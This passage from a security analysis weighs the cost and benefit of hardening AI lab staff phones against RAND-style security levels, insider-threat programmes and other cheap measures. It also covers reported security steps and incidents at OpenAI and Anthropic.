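Hardening phones takes little staff time, even counting the disruption it causes. If 1,000 employees each spent ten minutes switching the mode on, then lost five minutes a week to blocked attachments and faulty websites, the total over a 50-week year would be about 4,300 hours, or a little more than two full-time jobs. These minutes are invented, but the total would have to be many times larger to match the other items on RAND's lists.

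At SL3, RAND expects a lab's security team to have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the headcount, whichever is larger. A lab with 1,000 employees would need 50. RAND also expects the lab to hire an elite outside team to attack its systems, and to give that team its code and a set of employee credentials. At SL4, RAND expects a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with hacking groups as capable as those that states run.

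The higher levels reduce research output and add salary costs. At SL4 the security team can veto changes to products and working practices, even commercially important ones. ISL4 bars developers who work with sensitive insights from using outside companies' cloud-based coding assistants. It also requires people in high-privilege jobs to rotate and take time off. If these rules slow 500 researchers by 10 percent, the lab loses 50 researcher-years annually, more than 20 times the cost of hardening every phone.

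This money buys a lot of protection that phone hardening can't provide. An insider-threat programme is the clearest example, because recruiting someone is easier than most people assume. RAND points out that spies can recruit employees without admitting to being spies. A spy can tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that a leak would slow it down, or pay an employee to "test" a product that is really a way into the lab. That employee may never learn which government benefited. A colleague who knows what to look for may notice such an approach, which a hardened phone would not prevent.

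Hardening competes more with other cheap measures than with these large programmes. Experts in the 2026 study rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, gaining access through former employees and tricking staff into helping. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, the code-sharing site, contain an unprotected password or key. A lab can search its own code for these automatically.

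A lab can also cut off departing employees' access at once and recover their devices. It can send staff fake phishing emails to find out who needs more training, and make it easy to report a lost laptop without blame. These measures work against attackers at every level, including those who would never try to hack a phone. A lab should take them before it asks anyone to use Lockdown Mode.

### Why a cheap measure can still come early

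RAND generally advises a lab to put one level properly in place before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. A lab that followed this advice strictly would leave hardened modes off until it had finished the first three levels for insights. But the reason for the advice barely applies to a setting that takes minutes to turn on.

A rough calculation shows when phone hardening should take priority over a larger measure. Suppose an insider programme takes 50 staff-years annually and lowers the risk of losing a secret by 20 percentage points, or 0.4 points per staff-year. Hardening takes about two staff-years. If the lab takes those from the insider programme, and the programme's effect shrinks in proportion, the risk rises by 0.8 points. Hardening is then worth doing if it lowers the risk by more than that.

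The table applies this test to gains from the report's earlier examples, which also rest on invented odds.

| Secret and attacker | Gain from hardening | More than 0.8 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken insight, OC4 attacker | 8.4 points | Yes |
| Weights, lab with hardware keys and strict session rules | 1.4 points | Yes, narrowly |
| Spoken insight, OC5 attacker | 0.12 points | No |

In each of these cases, the insider programme still provides more protection in total than hardening. Hardening comes early because each hour spent on it adds a lot of protection, but the lab soon runs out of useful hardening work. The calculation also assumes that both measures need the same people. In practice, hardening takes each researcher a few minutes, while the insider programme needs investigators and managers, so a lab can usually do both.

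Time is another reason to start with phones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that might need ISL4 to begin early on shielded rooms, building changes that keep outsiders from seeing or hearing in, and staff screening, because these take a long time to put in place. In the meantime, researchers will keep talking in ordinary rooms, and hardened phones give those conversations some protection from the first day. The phones become more useful as the lab closes other routes of attack.

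A lab should still enrol its phones in central management before turning on Lockdown Mode, because an iPhone can't enrol while that mode is on.

### What the labs say they are doing

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described measures from the higher levels. Wilkins, relaying a *Financial Times* report in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, writes that in 2025 OpenAI was using fingerprint checks at its offices and blocking its computers from the internet unless someone approved the connection. City AM adds that the company developed sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments. Fingerprint entry and isolated networks are both ISL4 measures.

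Anthropic said in 2025 that it would sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, as NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported. It also planned to create several clearance levels for employees and to base access to sensitive data on their roles.

A company with a few ISL4 measures isn't at ISL4, because that level also requires the measures in every level below it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. Staff began raising security concerns before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the company may have dealt with part of the problem since. If access is still that wide, OpenAI lacks the need-to-know sharing that is part of ISL2, and restricting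 access would protect its insights better than hardening every phone in the company.

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a person familiar with the matter. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, doubts that any leading lab will go far enough. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If he is right, labs will resist the measures that slow research most and are more likely to adopt those that slow it little, such as phone hardening.

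Asked about the staff concerns, OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. That is a weaker claim than saying it meets RAND's SL4 standard, which requires defences that would likely stop most standard operations by states.

Much of the security advice that AI companies give their staff is about human spies. OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about work and turns out to be a spy, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Company leaders have also warned of bribes, seduction and eavesdropping in cafes, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

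OpenAI's advice covers phones in one respect. It tells employees to use a privacy screen on public transport, according to World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, which relays the *New York Post*. A privacy screen stops the next passenger from reading a message, but spyware on the phone can still read it. Staff also have to wipe whiteboards before leaving a meeting room.

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with planting a recording device in one of the company's executive conference rooms. They say he hid it behind a television. According to a court filing reported by The Indian Express, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had charged him only under a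 recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint.

If the allegations are true, neither Lockdown Mode nor a phone locker would have kept that recorder out of the room. Physical sweeps like those Anthropic announced could find one. The alleged use of the AI tool matches a risk described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that an internal assistant with broad access will show employees information the lab meant to keep from them. To close that gap, a lab has to limit what the assistant can read for each user.

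### What hardening adds against each attacker

Hardening phones also protects employees, even if the lab loses nothing. Spyware exposes their families, finances and private messages as well as their work. RAND notes that spies can threaten an employee's friends and relatives to gain cooperation. Stolen messages would show the spies whom to threaten. Labs already pay for other kinds of personal protection. Anthropic spent $2.7 million on personal security services, including for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to World Journal's report on the company's filing for a stock market listing.

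RAND thought that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. Against an operation by one of those states (OC5), a lab would need isolated systems and secure buildings before the settings on its phones made any noticeable difference.

The table gives a judgement for each class of attacker, based on the evidence and examples so far. The judgements assume that staff install updates promptly, unless otherwise noted.

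| Attacker | Weights | Insights | The staff themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Almost nothing | Almost nothing; asking questions is easier than hacking a phone | A little; updates do most of the work |
| OC2: one capable professional | Almost nothing; hardware keys matter more | A little, mainly on phones that miss updates | Some protection from thieves with second-hand exploits |
| OC3: criminal groups and industrial spies | A little, by protecting logins and the names of people with access | The largest gain if the attacker has a phone exploit and few other ways in; less if staff talk freely | A good deal, especially for people whom attackers single out |
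| OC3: an insider | Nothing | Nothing; the insider already has access | Little |
| OC4: standard state operations | A small gain, which shrinks once the lab uses hardware keys | A moderate gain, though the state keeps other routes | A good deal against commercial spyware, less against a state's own best tools |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | Close to nothing | Close to nothing | Little, though each attack may cost the state more |
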